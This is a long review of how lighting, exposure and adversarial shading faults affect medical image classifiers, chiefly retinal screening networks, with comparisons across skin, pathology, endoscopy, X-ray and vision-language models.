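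Training on altered pictures helped in the two cases where researchers tried it. Zhong and colleagues added random shadows during training, which reduced the attack's success rate from 98% to 59% on American signs and from 90% to 74% on German ones, and the attack needed far more attempts. Accuracy on unaltered signs fell by only about 0.1 percentage points. Huang and colleagues gave ResNet-50 extra training on 6,000 attacked photographs and 6,000 originals, and its accuracy on pictures with synthetic lightness changes rose from 58.9% to 62.0%. They did not compare it with a network given the same amount of extra training on ordinary pictures, so some of the gain may have come from the extra training alone.

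Tian and colleagues didn't retrain any networks on bias fields or vignetting, but they ran the vignetted pictures through Zero-DCE, a program that brightens dark photographs. This recovered 8 to 10 of the 46 to 53 points of accuracy lost to the free mask. They take this as a sign that the attack still works after vignetting correction, but Zero-DCE doesn't estimate and reverse the darkening caused by a lens, so a purpose-built correction might do better.

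### Worst cases and averages

These attacks measure worst-case error, and a clinic mostly needs to know the average. For a given set of lighting changes,

worst-case error = the share of pictures that at least one change in the set makes the model get wrong

average error = the sum, over all changes, of (how often the change occurs × the error rate under it)

Worst-case error and average error can differ greatly. Suppose that, for every photograph, one in 1,000 of the lighting conditions a clinic might produce would change the grade, and that all the conditions are equally common. A perfect search would find such a condition for every photograph, so the worst-case error would be 100%, while the average error would be 0.1%.

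A successful search therefore shows only that a failure exists within the set, which is useful only if the set is realistic. An unsuccessful search does not prove that there is no failure, because the program may have missed a harmful change. The 9% to 21% for the lens formula is a lower bound on the worst case within the limits that Tian and colleagues chose.

On the American signs where it succeeded, the shadow search needed an average of 91 attempts, or 27 with a much darker shadow, so damaging shadows can't have been extremely rare. But these figures don't convert into a failure rate, because the search uses earlier attempts to choose later ones, and Zhong and colleagues don't report a failure rate for random shadows.

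Developers don't need an attack to test the simplest changes. A uniform exposure error has one parameter, so a developer can test each photograph at every tenth of a stop from −3 to +3, which takes 61 versions. The results closely estimate the worst case, and weighting them by how often each exposure occurs also gives the average. Four parameters with ten values each would take 10,000 versions per photograph, and at that point searching for the worst case starts to save a lot of work over testing every combination.

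### Attacks as stress tests

One reason to test classifiers with attacks is that someone might carry one out. Zbrzezny and Grzybowski (2023), in *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, review attacks in ophthalmology and describe financial motives for them, giving the example of a hypothetical doctor who fixes a misleading pattern to the camera lens so that every patient appears to need treatment. But a badly set camera is much more likely in a clinic than sabotage, and a network that resists attacks found by a clever search may still fail under the plain underexposure that occurs every week. Zbrzezny and Grzybowski also repeat a warning from earlier research against judging medical networks by attacks designed for ordinary photographs.

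The better argument for searching is that it can find failures too rare to show up reliably in an ordinary test set. Suppose a certain kind of shading makes a network misgrade one in every 200 photographs that have it. A test set with 100 such photographs would contain no failures about 61% of the time (0.995^100), and the developers might conclude that the shading was harmless. The fault could still occur hundreds of times in a large screening programme. A search can find it with far fewer photographs because it targets the harmful cases rather than relying on chance to include them. Tian and colleagues suggest using bias fields in this way, to generate test cases for networks.

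That reply justifies using attacks to find faults, but not to rank networks by safety or to predict errors in patients. As with the retinal attack, random changes of matched strength would be a useful comparison. *MedFM-Robust* (2026), a benchmark for medical models, shows one way to match strength, which is to adjust each alteration until the picture's SSIM falls within a chosen range. Random changes don't necessarily give a clinical error rate either. *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?* (2026) applies bias fields at five fixed strengths and warns that these aren't calibrated to grades of clinical image quality. After a search finds a harmful kind of shading, someone still has to count how often the clinic's cameras produce it.

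## How much do ordinary lighting faults harm retinal grading?

Simulated lighting faults have lowered the AUC of retinal classifiers by roughly 0.02 to 0.09, which is far less damage than the deliberate attacks do. Even a small fall in AUC can affect many patients, because a clinic uses a fixed threshold. The evidence from real photographs is harder to interpret. None of the studies photographed the same eyes at several exposures, which would be the retinal equivalent of the camera tests on everyday pictures.

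### Why the retina is hard to light

A fundus camera's light has to enter and leave through the pupil. Many cameras send it in through a ring near the pupil's edge and collect it through the centre, which helps keep reflections from the cornea out of the picture. If the camera is off-centre, or the pupil is smaller than the ring, the iris blocks some of the light and part of the photograph goes dark. Stray reflections from the front of the eye can also leave a bright crescent along one edge of the photograph.

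Screening programmes often use non-mydriatic cameras, which don't require drops to widen the pupil. Srinivasan, Surya and colleagues (2022), in *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras*, list minimum pupil sizes of about 3.5 to 4 mm for the cameras they studied. A 3 mm pupil has (3/4)², or 56%, of the area of a 4 mm pupil. If the light filled the pupil evenly, the smaller one would let in 0.8 of a stop less light, before any loss on the way out. Pupils get smaller with age. They also shrink after each flash, so a second photograph taken too soon can be darker than the first.

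Cataract, a clouding of the eye's lens, dims the picture and adds haze. A lens that passes 70% of the light in each direction returns 49%, a loss of one stop. A stronger flash can make up for the loss, but it also brightens the haze, which is scattered light. Suppose the haze halves every pixel value and then adds 60. Retina at 120 stays at 120, while a microaneurysm at 100 rises to 110. The picture is as bright as before, but the lesion has lost so much contrast, half of it, that the dark-spot filter described earlier no longer responds to it.

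The retina is curved, so its outer parts receive light at a different angle and often look darker than the centre. Ishihara and Matsumoto (2023), in *Comparing the Robustness of ResNet, Swin-Transformer, and MLP-Mixer under Unique Distribution Shifts*, add that stray light can disrupt the camera's auto-exposure, and that the camera's distance from the eye affects how evenly the picture is lit.

### What each fault can hide or imitate

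The table follows from optics and how cameras store light. The studies below don't test the table directly, because they count errors by photograph rather than by lesion.

| Fault | Common cause | Could hide | Could imitate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underexposure | Small pupil, weak flash, cataract | Microaneurysms and small haemorrhages | Microaneurysms, through specks of noise |
| Overexposure | Flash too strong | Exudates and cotton wool spots, then red lesions | Pale lesions, through washed-out patches |
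| Haze | Cataract | Any faint lesion, including fine new vessels | Little in particular |
| Bright crescent | Misalignment | Whatever lies beneath it | Exudates |
| Shadow | Iris, eyelid or lashes | Lesions in the dark area | A large haemorrhage |

The effect in the second row of the table differs between colour channels. The retina reflects much more red light than green, so the red values in a photograph usually clip first. Blood absorbs green light strongly, so red lesions stand out best in the green values. A photograph that looks washed out may therefore still show haemorrhages clearly in green.

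The harm depends on which lesions the fault hides. A patient with microaneurysms and a few exudates has grade 2 disease, but if overexposure hides the exudates, the photograph shows only grade 1, and many programmes wouldn't refer the patient. Grade 3 can depend on finding numerous haemorrhages in every quarter of the retina, so a shadow over one quarter could lower the grade to 2. That patient would still see a specialist, though perhaps less urgently.

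### Simulated lighting faults

Ishihara and Matsumoto trained nine networks to detect referable retinopathy in EyePACS photographs, then added faults to the test pictures one type at a time. Three were ResNets, which are convolutional networks. Four were Swin Transformers, which divide the picture into patches and learn how the patches relate. Two were MLP-Mixers, which combine patches with simpler layers. The table gives the range of AUC lost within each family.

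| Simulated fault | ResNet | Swin Transformer | MLP-Mixer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 0.041–0.059 | 0.028–0.049 | 0.078–0.086 |
| Blur | 0.030–0.083 | 0.005–0.037 | 0.019–0.027 |
| Dust and grains on the lens | 0.025–0.054 | 0.012–0.027 | 0.011–0.019 |

Lighting was generally the most damaging fault for the Swin Transformers and MLP-Mixers. The Swin Transformers started with the highest AUC, 0.912 to 0.923, which fell to between 0.871 and 0.887 under the lighting fault. Larger ResNets tended to lose more than smaller ones, while larger Swin Transformers and MLP-Mixers lost less.

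The lighting fault is a mixture of several changes, so the test separates lighting from blur but not exposure from contrast. For an original picture x, the altered picture is

x′ = clip(α × (J × G + x) + β)

where J × G is a soft-edged patch that is brighter or darker than its surroundings, α changes the contrast and β the overall brightness. The software also changes the colour saturation. The patch is added, but real light multiplies. A simulated shadow that subtracts 40 takes retina from 120 to 80 and a lesion from 100 to 60, so the gap stays at 20. A real shadow that darkened the retina to 80 would leave the lesion at about 67, a gap of 13. For shadows, then, the simulation probably understates the damage.

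AUC alone doesn't show whether a fault causes missed disease or false referrals. Ishihara and Matsumoto also measured calibration error, the average gap between a network's predicted probability of disease and the true frequency. Under the lighting fault, this error rose by 0.009 to 0.018 for the Swin Transformers and by 0.034 to 0.042 for the MLP-Mixers. These are small increases in an average, and they don't show whether the predicted probabilities became too high or too low.

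In *Robust Retinal AI*, Issayev and Ziro (2025) did report sensitivity. They trained a ResNet-50 on EyePACS and multiplied the stored pixel values of test photographs by 0.5 or 1.5. Under the approximate tone curve, that is equivalent to about 2.2 stops less light or 1.3 stops more.

| Test photographs | AUC | Sensitivity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered EyePACS | 0.904 | 86.8 |
| Darkened, × 0.5 | 0.882 | 81.5 |
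| Brightened, × 1.5 | 0.861 | 78.7 |
| Strong blur | 0.842 | 74.6 |
| Resolution cut to a quarter | 0.830 | 73.1 |

In WHO's illustrative population, 90 people need a specialist. At these sensitivities, screening would miss 12 of them with unaltered photographs, 17 with darkened ones and 19 with brightened ones. Brightening did more harm than darkening, although it was a smaller change in stops. Clipping is a likely reason, since multiplying by 1.5 pushes every stored value above 170 to the maximum.

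But the comparison is seriously flawed, because the unaltered photographs came from EyePACS, while Issayev and Ziro describe the altered ones as coming from three other collections, where the network was less accurate even on unaltered photographs. Weighting the results on those unaltered photographs by the size of each collection gives a baseline AUC of about 0.885 and a sensitivity of about 83%. Against that baseline, darkening lowered AUC by almost nothing and sensitivity by less than two percentage points, while brightening lowered AUC by about 0.02 and sensitivity by four to five points. The loss from overexposure is therefore more credible than the loss from underexposure.

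The two papers disagree about whether lighting or blur matters more, mostly because of how strong the researchers made each fault. Ishihara and Matsumoto suggest that their blur may have been too mild to have much effect, while Issayev and Ziro's stronger blur did more damage than either brightness change. A clinic can use either ranking only if the faults tested were about as strong as those its own cameras produce.

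Both papers also report tests on photographs shrunk to 224 × 224 pixels. In *Reproduction study using public data*, Voets, Møllersen and Bongo (2019) believe that ophthalmologists would find lesions hard to see even at 299 × 299. If shrinking has already removed the smallest microaneurysms, a lighting fault can't hide them, so tests at this size may understate the harm to a system that uses more detailed images. The tests also leave out the sensor noise found in a real underexposed photograph.

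Some recent robustness tests omit brightness. *Quasi-multimodal-based pathophysiological feature learning for retinal disease diagnosis* (2026) tests blur, sharpening and distortion, and reports that grading accuracy falls from 84.2% to 82.5% at worst. It uses sharpening to represent changes in the pupil, which leaves out their most obvious effect, a change in the amount of light.

### Retinal foundation models

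RETFound is a foundation model for the eye, meaning a large network that learns from a broad collection of data before developers adapt it to particular tasks. Its developers trained it on 1.6 million retinal images by hiding parts of each image and having the network fill them in. The evidence so far is mixed on whether such broad training makes a network more tolerant of bad lighting.

Sulman, Saeed and colleagues (2026), in *RetinaGuard*, adapted RETFound to flag abnormal retinas and identify 24 conditions, including diabetic retinopathy, then tested it on photographs with six synthetic corruptions, including darkening and overexposure. They counted a decision as unsafe if the network was wrong about whether the retina was abnormal or missed at least one disease that was present. As the corruptions got stronger, AUC declined gradually, but the rate of unsafe decisions rose sharply. That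 rate was 35.8% on unaltered photographs and 72.0% under severe blur.

A fixed threshold can produce this gap between the two measures. Most of the unsafe decisions under severe blur must have involved missed disease, because only 20.9% of the test photographs were normal, so false alarms on healthy eyes can account for at most 20.9 of the 72.0 percentage points. The network therefore either called the retina normal or missed a disease in at least 65% of the abnormal photographs.

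The most important result on exposure comes from a second model that Sulman and colleagues trained to predict, from RETFound's uncertainty and other signals, when RETFound's decision would be unsafe. The predicted risk rose as photographs got darker, as it should, but fell under severe overexposure. A clinic that sent only high-risk cases to a human grader might accept RETFound's answer on a badly overexposed photograph, unless a separate quality check removed it first. The corruptions were synthetic, so the result may not hold for every real camera fault.

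Pretraining on retinal images did not guarantee higher accuracy either. On unaltered photographs, RETFound had an average AUC of 0.925, compared with 0.952 for ConvNeXt-B, which was pretrained on everyday pictures.

In *Interpretable Fundus Image Classification via Ring-Based Retinal Vasculature Features*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) removed differences in lighting instead of adding a lighting fault. They used RETFound to sort photographs into healthy, diabetic retinopathy and glaucoma, and edited only the background, leaving the blood vessels and the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye) untouched.

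| Change to the background | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 80.6 |
| Detected lesions painted over | 80.3 |
| Contrast reduced | 76.3 |
| Brightness standardised | 76.0 |
| Colour standardised | 72.5 |
| Brightness, contrast and colour standardised | 68.2 |

Painting over lesions barely changed the classifier's performance, whereas standardising brightness lowered it by 4.6 points. One explanation is that the healthy and diseased photographs in this collection differed in overall brightness, and the classifier used that difference to tell them apart. If so, a change of exposure could alter its answer even with every lesion still visible. Li and colleagues warn against attributing the result to camera bias alone, because the edits may also have altered real signs of disease, and the software that painted over lesions may have missed some. The collection certainly contained one misleading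 clue, which was that healthy photographs had a slightly larger circular field than diseased ones. Cropping all of them to the same area lowered accuracy from 92.7% to 80.6%.

### Eight cameras in Thailand

Srinivasan and colleagues compared eight non-mydriatic cameras, with resolutions from 2 to 18 megapixels, using photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. Retina specialists had graded 19,408 photographs of 4,852 people and judged 4,057 of the photographs (20.9%) ungradable. On gradable photographs, the algorithm's sensitivity ranged from 89.7% to 98.7% across the cameras, and its specificity from 93.3% to 98.2%. The programme's human graders found less of the disease, with sensitivities from 43.6% to 85.6%.

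The algorithm's reported sensitivity on ungradable photographs ranged from 39.6% to 96.4%. Specialists had judged these photographs too poor to grade, so there is no reliable diagnosis to check the algorithm against, and the low figures don't establish that poor images made it worse at finding disease.

These figures almost certainly measure how often the algorithm and the human graders recognised that a photograph was ungradable, not how often they detected disease. The Kowa Nonmyd WX camera had 45 ungradable photographs. The algorithm's sensitivity for that camera was 84.4%, which is 38 out of 45, and the human graders' was 60.0%, which is 27 out of 45. For the Nidek AFC 210, the margin of error fits a calculation using all 834 of its ungradable photographs. Sensitivity for disease would be calculated from the much smaller number of photographs that showed disease.

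For all eight cameras combined, that happened with about three-quarters of the ungradable photographs. The study doesn't establish whether the algorithm's answers on the rest were right, so it can't show that diagnosis stays accurate when quality is poor. Srinivasan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the algorithm's diagnostic performance was more consistent than that of human graders across images of varying quality.

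The ranking of the cameras is also doubtful. For several of them, the margin of error fits the number of ungradable photographs listed for a different camera, so some rows may have been mixed up. Each camera was also used on different patients, so a difference between two cameras could come from the patients.

A photograph could count towards the 20.9% because of a dark shadow, but also because of other artefacts or because the macula, the centre of the retina, was out of view, so the figure isn't a rate of lighting faults alone. Srinivasan and colleagues also counted images as ungradable if either eye was, so some good photographs may be included. People with ungradable photographs were 66 on average, compared with 58 for the others, which fits the optical explanation because older people tend to have smaller pupils and more cataract. Rates elsewhere vary widely. *Sensitivity and specificity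 of automated analysis of single-field non-mydriatic fundus photographs* reports acceptable quality in 96.1% of cases and cites earlier rates of about 70% to 95%.

### Poor photographs in EyePACS

The public EyePACS collection contains a similar share of poor photographs. Voets and colleagues used it when they tried to reproduce a well-known 2016 retinopathy classifier, and found 19.9% of the pictures ungradable. One of the three researchers, who isn't an ophthalmologist, judged all the pictures, following the original study's instructions. The team also cites an estimate of 25%. Their ungradable examples are out of focus, underexposed or overexposed, but they don't count these faults separately.

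They then trained a version of their classifier without the ungradable photographs and found no significant improvement. This suggests that poor pictures in the training set did little harm, perhaps because the classifier also learned some tolerance from them. Showing that it grades poor pictures well would require separate results for gradable and ungradable test photographs.

The reproduction's classifier reached an AUC of 0.951 on EyePACS and 0.853 on Messidor-2, a French collection, compared with 0.99 on both test sets in the original study. Voets and colleagues think the original study's higher-quality data probably explain part of the gap. They also had only one grade per image, whereas several ophthalmologists had regraded the original study's images. The settings and cameras may have differed too.

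That count affects how to read the simulated tests, because they took their unaltered photographs from EyePACS. If a fifth of those photographs were poor, poor quality had already lowered the starting AUC somewhat. Networks trained on EyePACS also had bad exposures in their training data, so a network trained only on carefully selected photographs might lose more AUC in the same tests.

### Missed disease or false referral?

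Yip, Lim and colleagues (2020), in *Technical and imaging factors influencing performance of deep learning systems*, measured how several properties of fundus photographs affect the detection of referable disease. They also examined cataract surgery, which is relevant to lighting because it replaces the cloudy lens with a clear artificial one, but they didn't test brightness. The table puts their results beside those for edited brightness, with the better condition first.

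| Comparison | Sensitivity (%) | Specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered → darkened, Issayev and Ziro | 86.8 → 81.5 | Not reported |
| Unaltered → brightened, Issayev and Ziro | 86.8 → 78.7 | Not reported |
| Artificial → natural lens, Yip and colleagues | 93.4 → 91.1 | 84.2 → 76.1 |
| 350 → 150 KB file, Yip and colleagues | 90.5 → 90.5 | 91.9 → 72.4 |

In eyes with a natural lens, the main problem was false referral. The difference in sensitivity was within the margin of error. WHO's illustrative population includes 910 people who don't need a specialist, and the fall in specificity would add about 74 unnecessary referrals among them. Yip and colleagues had already removed photographs that graders considered ungradable, so specificity fell even on pictures that a person would have accepted.

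The comparison can't show that dim light was responsible. Cataract adds haze and blur as well as darkness, and many natural lenses are clear. The two groups also consisted of different eyes, and people who have had surgery may differ from those who haven't in age and disease. Photographing the same eyes before and after surgery would remove much of this uncertainty, but brightness, haze and blur would still change together.

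File compression, which discards detail to save space, also caused false referrals. At 150 KB, the network flagged many more healthy eyes, and a map of the areas that influenced its decision on one of them highlighted blocky patches left by the compression. At 250 KB, however, sensitivity was down to 83.5%, so the balance between missed disease and false alarms changed with the amount of compression. Likewise, a brightness change that mostly causes one of these errors at one strength may not do so at another.

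### Camera, clinic and patient

Studies that test a network on a new collection of photographs usually change the lighting, camera and patients together. RETFound's AUC for detecting abnormal retinas fell from 0.974 to 0.663 when Sulman and colleagues tested it on photographs from other cameras and another population, but they attribute part of the fall to unreliable labels. In *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks in Diabetic Retinopathy Grading* (2025), Biswas, Khan and colleagues trained a network on EyePACS, and it correctly graded only 49.5% of the photographs in an Indian collection. They list lighting among several possible causes, including the camera, its operator and the patients' ages.

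They did find that many of the Indian photographs had spots in the same places, probably from dust or smudges on the lens, and that the network responded to them. A dark spot of this kind could look like a small haemorrhage at any exposure.

Networks can grade accurately even when photographs are taken in difficult conditions. *Using deep learning to detect diabetic retinopathy on handheld non-mydriatic retinal images* describes a network trained on photographs of 16,247 eyes. Field workers without technical training took the photographs at 20 sites in India, using handheld cameras and no eye drops. The network reached an AUC of 0.99, with a sensitivity of 93.9% and a specificity of 96.0%. It probably helped that the training photographs were the same kind the network would grade in use. But the training and test photographs came from the same project, so the result doesn't show how accurate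 the network would be on photographs with another camera's lighting faults.

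## Are other medical images affected in the same way?

Changes in brightness, contrast and colour also alter classifiers' answers on skin photographs, microscope images and X-rays. Measured accuracy losses range from almost none to about 30 percentage points. Much of that range probably reflects how strongly researchers altered the images, but the imaging physics also differs. A camera pointed at skin records reflected light, as a fundus camera does. A microscope records light that has passed through stained tissue, and an X-ray machine uses no visible light.

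### Corruptions chosen for each kind of image

ImageNet-C applies the same 15 corruptions to every picture. *MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024) instead uses corruptions chosen to suit each of 12 collections of medical images, and applies each corruption at five strengths. The table shows the corruptions that affect light and colour.

| Images | Brightness | Contrast | Also |
|---|---|---|---|
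| Retinal photographs | Lowered | Lowered | |
| Skin lesions | Raised and lowered | Raised and lowered | |
| Pathology slides, blood cells | Raised and lowered | Raised and lowered | Colour saturation |
| Chest X-rays, abdominal CT | Raised and lowered | Raised and lowered | Tone curve |
| Retinal OCT (cross-sections of the retina's layers) | Unchanged | Lowered | |

The retinal set therefore has no overexposed photographs, although Issayev and Ziro's tests suggest that overexposure does at least as much harm as underexposure.

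Di Salvo and colleagues trained five networks on unaltered pictures and measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each category so that a rare disease counts as much as a common one. Averaged over all the collections and corruptions, which include noise, blur and compression as well as changes of light and colour, ResNet-50 fell from 75.4% to 56.2%, while ViT-B/16, a transformer, fell only from 78.9% to 72.0%. They also report a single error score for brightness, contrast and saturation combined, with AlexNet set at 100. ViT-B/16 scored 80 and ResNet-50 scored 148. On unaltered pictures, ResNet-50 made only about 1.15 times as many errors as AlexNet, so changes of light and colour hurt it considerably more than they hurt AlexNet. ResNet-50 had done far better than AlexNet on ImageNet-C, and Di Salvo and colleagues suggest that the much smaller medical training sets may explain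 the reversal.

### Skin photographs

Doctors photograph skin lesions with ordinary cameras or through a dermoscope, a handheld magnifier with its own lamp. A common task for a classifier is to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from a nevus, an ordinary mole.

Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, trained classifiers that matched or beat dermatologists at identifying melanoma. They then rotated and flipped the test photographs and changed their brightness and contrast. One test set had 101 lesions from patients whose photographs had been sent to a dermatologist for a remote opinion. For this set, the researchers set the melanoma threshold at a predicted probability of 20.9%, which gave the same sensitivity as the dermatologists' decisions. At least one edit moved the prediction across the threshold for 16 lesions (15.8%).

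The median change in predicted probability across the main test sets was small, at 1.4 percentage points. That is enough to move a lesion from 20% to 21.4% and reverse the decision, so some of the 16 were probably borderline cases. The count also includes reversals caused by rotation alone, which the paper doesn't separate from those caused by light. Still, ordinary training with altered pictures did not make the networks stable, even though it included all these kinds of edit.

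Young and colleagues also had several photographs of the same lesion from one visit, which the retinal studies lacked. Of 79 lesions with repeat photographs, 24 (30%) received inconsistent answers. The repeats differed in angle and magnification, and possibly in lighting, so the 30% isn't a measure of exposure error. It does show that a patient's result can depend on which of several routine photographs the clinic submits.

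In *A benchmark for neural network robustness in skin cancer classification*, Maron, Schlager and colleagues used dermoscope images of 194 melanomas and 125 nevi, all confirmed by biopsy. They made one set of degraded copies and another of sequences in which the image changes slightly at each step, much like ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P. All four convolutional networks they tested were susceptible to both. *Robustness of convolutional neural networks in recognition of pigmented skin lesions* (2021) tested three methods of making such networks more robust. The methods helped more on artificially altered images than on natural ones, where the gains were minor. AugMix and DeepAugment showed a similar pattern on everyday photographs.

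### Does skin tone change the effect of bad lighting?

It could, because darker skin reflects less light, and moles on it may also contrast less with their surroundings. Suppose that light skin reflects 60% of the light and a mole on it 20%, while dark skin reflects 12% and a mole on it 8%. These figures are only illustrative. With the approximate tone curve, and one camera setting for both patients, the stored values are:

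| | Skin | Mole | Gap | Gap at −2 stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light skin | 202 | 123 | 79 | 43 |
| Dark skin | 97 | 81 | 16 | 9 |

Noise could hide a gap of 9 much more easily than a gap of 43. In a close-up, auto-exposure might brighten dark skin by 2.3 stops to match light skin, which would widen the gap dark skin has at normal exposure to about 34. If the camera raised the ISO to do this, it would also amplify the noise. Overexposure would harm images of light skin sooner, because in this example light skin clips after about 0.7 of a stop and dark skin after about three.

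Young and colleagues couldn't test this because they had mostly older, white participants and reported too little data to judge how well the classifiers work on darker skin. A proper test would photograph people with a range of skin tones at several exposures and compare how much sensitivity each group loses. Comparing accuracy only in good light wouldn't show whether exposure changes affect some skin tones more than others.

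### Microscope slides

To diagnose cancer from a tissue sample, a pathologist cuts a thin slice, stains it and looks at it with light shining through. The light that reaches the camera depends on the lamp and the stain:

x = L × T^s

L is the lamp's brightness, T is the share of light that passes through normally stained tissue, and s is the stain's strength, where 1 is normal. If T is 0.5, halving the lamp's brightness darkens the tissue from 0.5 to 0.25 and the clear glass beside it from 1 to 0.5. Doubling the stain also darkens the tissue to 0.25 but leaves the glass at 1. Dividing by the brightness of the clear glass would correct the lamp error, apart from noise and clipping, but not the change in staining. Stains also absorb some colours more than others, so staining differences between laboratories change hue as well as darkness.

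Di Salvo and colleagues note that images of blood cells have similar faults, and some tests on these images report separate figures for colour or brightness. In *MedMamba* (2024), which introduced a new type of classifier, changing the colour temperature (the balance between warm and cool tones) lowered accuracy on blood cells from 98.4% to 95.1%, the largest drop from any change tested. Blood cells are easier to tell apart than many tissue samples, so the loss on pathology slides could be larger.

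### Endoscopy

An endoscope's light is at the tip of a tube inside the body. The light weakens roughly with the square of the distance, so a fold of bowel 1 cm away receives about 16 times as much as one at 4 cm, a difference of four stops. No single exposure suits both folds, and the nearer one may clip while the farther one is almost black. Wet tissue also reflects the lamp like a mirror, and the glare could hide a polyp, a growth that can turn into cancer. However, the bright spots move with the camera, so the next frame of the video may show what the glare covered, whereas a retinal grader often has only one or two photographs of each eye.

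MedMamba's tests included pictures taken inside the ear, where, as in the bowel, the light comes from the instrument. Rotating those pictures reduced the model's performance more than any other change tested. This is weak evidence about bowel images, because the distance between camera and tissue varies far more there and glare shifts from frame to frame.

### Chest X-rays

In radiography, exposure means the amount of X-ray radiation, not light. *Deep Learning–Based Estimation of Radiographic Position* lists the settings that control dose and image quality: the tube's voltage (kVp), its current multiplied by time (mAs), and the distance from the tube to the detector. At a fixed voltage,

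radiation reaching the detector ∝ mAs / distance²

The voltage of an X-ray tube also changes how strongly the rays penetrate. A higher voltage reduces the contrast between bone and soft tissue, an effect that changing a camera's exposure doesn't have.

Radiographers can't just add radiation to get a better picture, because it carries a small risk of cancer. *WE‐UNet*, a paper on reducing doses, describes the rule that they should use the lowest dose that still gives a diagnostic image. It puts a typical chest X-ray at about 0.05 millisieverts, roughly the dose from a transatlantic flight. A wrong setting can mean exposing the patient to a second dose, whereas retaking a retinal photograph requires only time and another flash.

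A low dose doesn't have to make the picture look dark. If I₀ is the radiation sent in and a is the total absorption along one path through the body, the detector receives I₀ × e^(−a). Taking the logarithm gives

log(signal) = log I₀ − a

so doubling the dose adds the same constant at every pixel. Digital systems commonly take this logarithm and rescale the result for display, which removes the constant. The underexposed X-ray then has normal brightness but more noise. With photon noise alone, a quarter of the dose halves the ratio of signal to noise. *Pulmonary abnormality screening on chest x-rays from different machine specifications* reports that mobile machines usually give noisier images than fixed ones, because their generators are less powerful, and that the type of detector affects quality even at the same dose.

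Brightness edits therefore reveal little about how radiation dose affects a classifier. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) multiplies the pixel values of chest X-rays by 0.3 to 2.2 and describes this as simulating exposure differences between scanners. But the multiplication adds no noise, so it is closer to testing differences in processing and display. *Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification* (2023) applies similar brightness, contrast and tone-curve changes to chest X-rays and skin lesions. These changes roughly imitate different lighting in the skin photographs, but mostly imitate different software in the X-rays.

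Processing can alter an X-ray considerably. Its files often hold 12 bits, or 4,096 grey levels, more than a radiologist can tell apart. Radiologists therefore apply a display window, which stretches a chosen range of levels across the screen and clips the rest:

displayed value = 255 × clip((x − lowest level) / (highest level − lowest level))

If a faint patch has the value 2,012 on tissue at 2,000, converting the full range to 8 bits stores both as 125, and the patch disappears. A window from 1,700 to 2,200 shows them as 159 and 153, but everything above 2,200 becomes white. *WindowNet* (2023) notes that the publishers of one large public collection reduced its X-rays to 8 bits before release, and finds that classifiers do better with 12. CT scanners express each tissue on a calibrated scale, but ordinary X-ray machines don't, so the same tissue can have different values at two hospitals.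 *Learning to Harmonize Cross-vendor X-ray Images by Non-linear Image Dynamics Correction* (2025) tested a classifier of breast density on three makes of scanner. Clipping one scanner's images to their display window gave a limited improvement on that scanner. The paper suggests that manual window settings and differences in the manufacturers' tone curves caused the remaining difficulty.

The overall pattern of grey levels also contains information unrelated to disease. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite earlier work in which software identified patients' race from only the number of pixels at each grey level. They also cite Lotter (2024) for the finding that technical settings such as view position (the direction in which the rays cross the chest) contribute strongly to recognition of race. The same settings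 could mislead a classifier that diagnoses disease. Staff often use mobile machines for patients too ill to stand, so a classifier might learn to treat the look of a mobile X-ray as a sign of illness.

Sutariya and Petersen trained a network on X-rays from one collection and tested it on another. Its AUC for diagnosis was 0.764 on the first collection and 0.742 on the second. When they evened out local contrast in all the training and test images, the AUCs were 0.765 and 0.738. Differences in local contrast therefore probably don't explain much of the drop, although other ways of adjusting contrast might have had a different effect.

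How much a fault matters also depends on the disease. Pneumonia often appears as a hazy patch covering thousands of pixels, so averaging over them can recover it from noise that would hide a microaneurysm. But smooth shading can resemble haze more easily than a small red dot, and the bias-field attack on chest X-rays used such shading.

Camera exposure affects X-ray images when someone photographs the film or screen. *CheXphoto* (2020) collected such photographs and made synthetic versions with glare and altered brightness and contrast. A physician checked that the altered images were still good enough for diagnosis.

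### Medical vision-language models

Imam, Marew and Yaqub (2025), in *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, applied seven corruptions to five kinds of medical image and reported the results for brightness and contrast separately. They tested versions of CLIP that other groups had trained on medical images and text, as well as their own model, RobustMedCLIP, which they adapted using a tenth of the unaltered training images. The table gives RobustMedCLIP's errors as a percentage of the original CLIP's errors on the same images.

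| Images | Unaltered | Brightness changed | Contrast changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 24.3 | 40.1 | 64.1 |
| Breast X-rays | 66.7 | 65.4 | 74.9 |
| Chest X-rays | 62.6 | 74.7 | 84.4 |
| Retinal photographs | 95.0 | 96.8 | 130.5 |
| Retinal OCT | 42.7 | 65.1 | 64.8 |

Contrast changes reduced RobustMedCLIP's advantage more than brightness changes did in every row except OCT, where the two reductions were about equal. But these ratios, like ImageNet-C's scores, don't show how the five kinds of image rank by accuracy lost. The retinal score barely moved when brightness changed, but both models may have lost accuracy together. The same doubt applies to Imam and colleagues' description of all the models as relatively resilient on retinal photographs.

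For blood cells they also give CLIP's accuracy, which makes it possible to convert the ratios. CLIP was wrong on 82.2% of unaltered pictures, so RobustMedCLIP was wrong on 24.3% of that, or 20%. The same calculation gives the following results, averaged over the five strengths:

| Blood-cell pictures | RobustMedCLIP's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 80 |
| Brightness changed | 68 |
| Contrast changed | 48 |

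This is a much larger loss than MedMamba's 3.3 points, but the models and the changes to the images differed. The other medical models barely lost any accuracy on blood cells because their accuracy was already very low. BioMedCLIP, for instance, scored 8.6% on unaltered pictures and 8.55% with the brightness changed, both below the 12.5% expected from guessing at random among eight types of cell.

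Results for OCT also disagree. RobustMedCLIP lost much of its advantage over CLIP when the brightness changed, yet *A spatial adaptive multi-scale ConvNeXt framework* reports a classifier whose accuracy of 98.39% changed by at most about 0.36 points under noise, blur and brightness changes. Many diseases appear in OCT as changes in the shape and thickness of the retina's layers, and these features remain intact when the brightness changes moderately. A classifier may therefore be able to tolerate such changes, but RobustMedCLIP's result suggests that tolerance also depends on the training and on the size of the brightness change.

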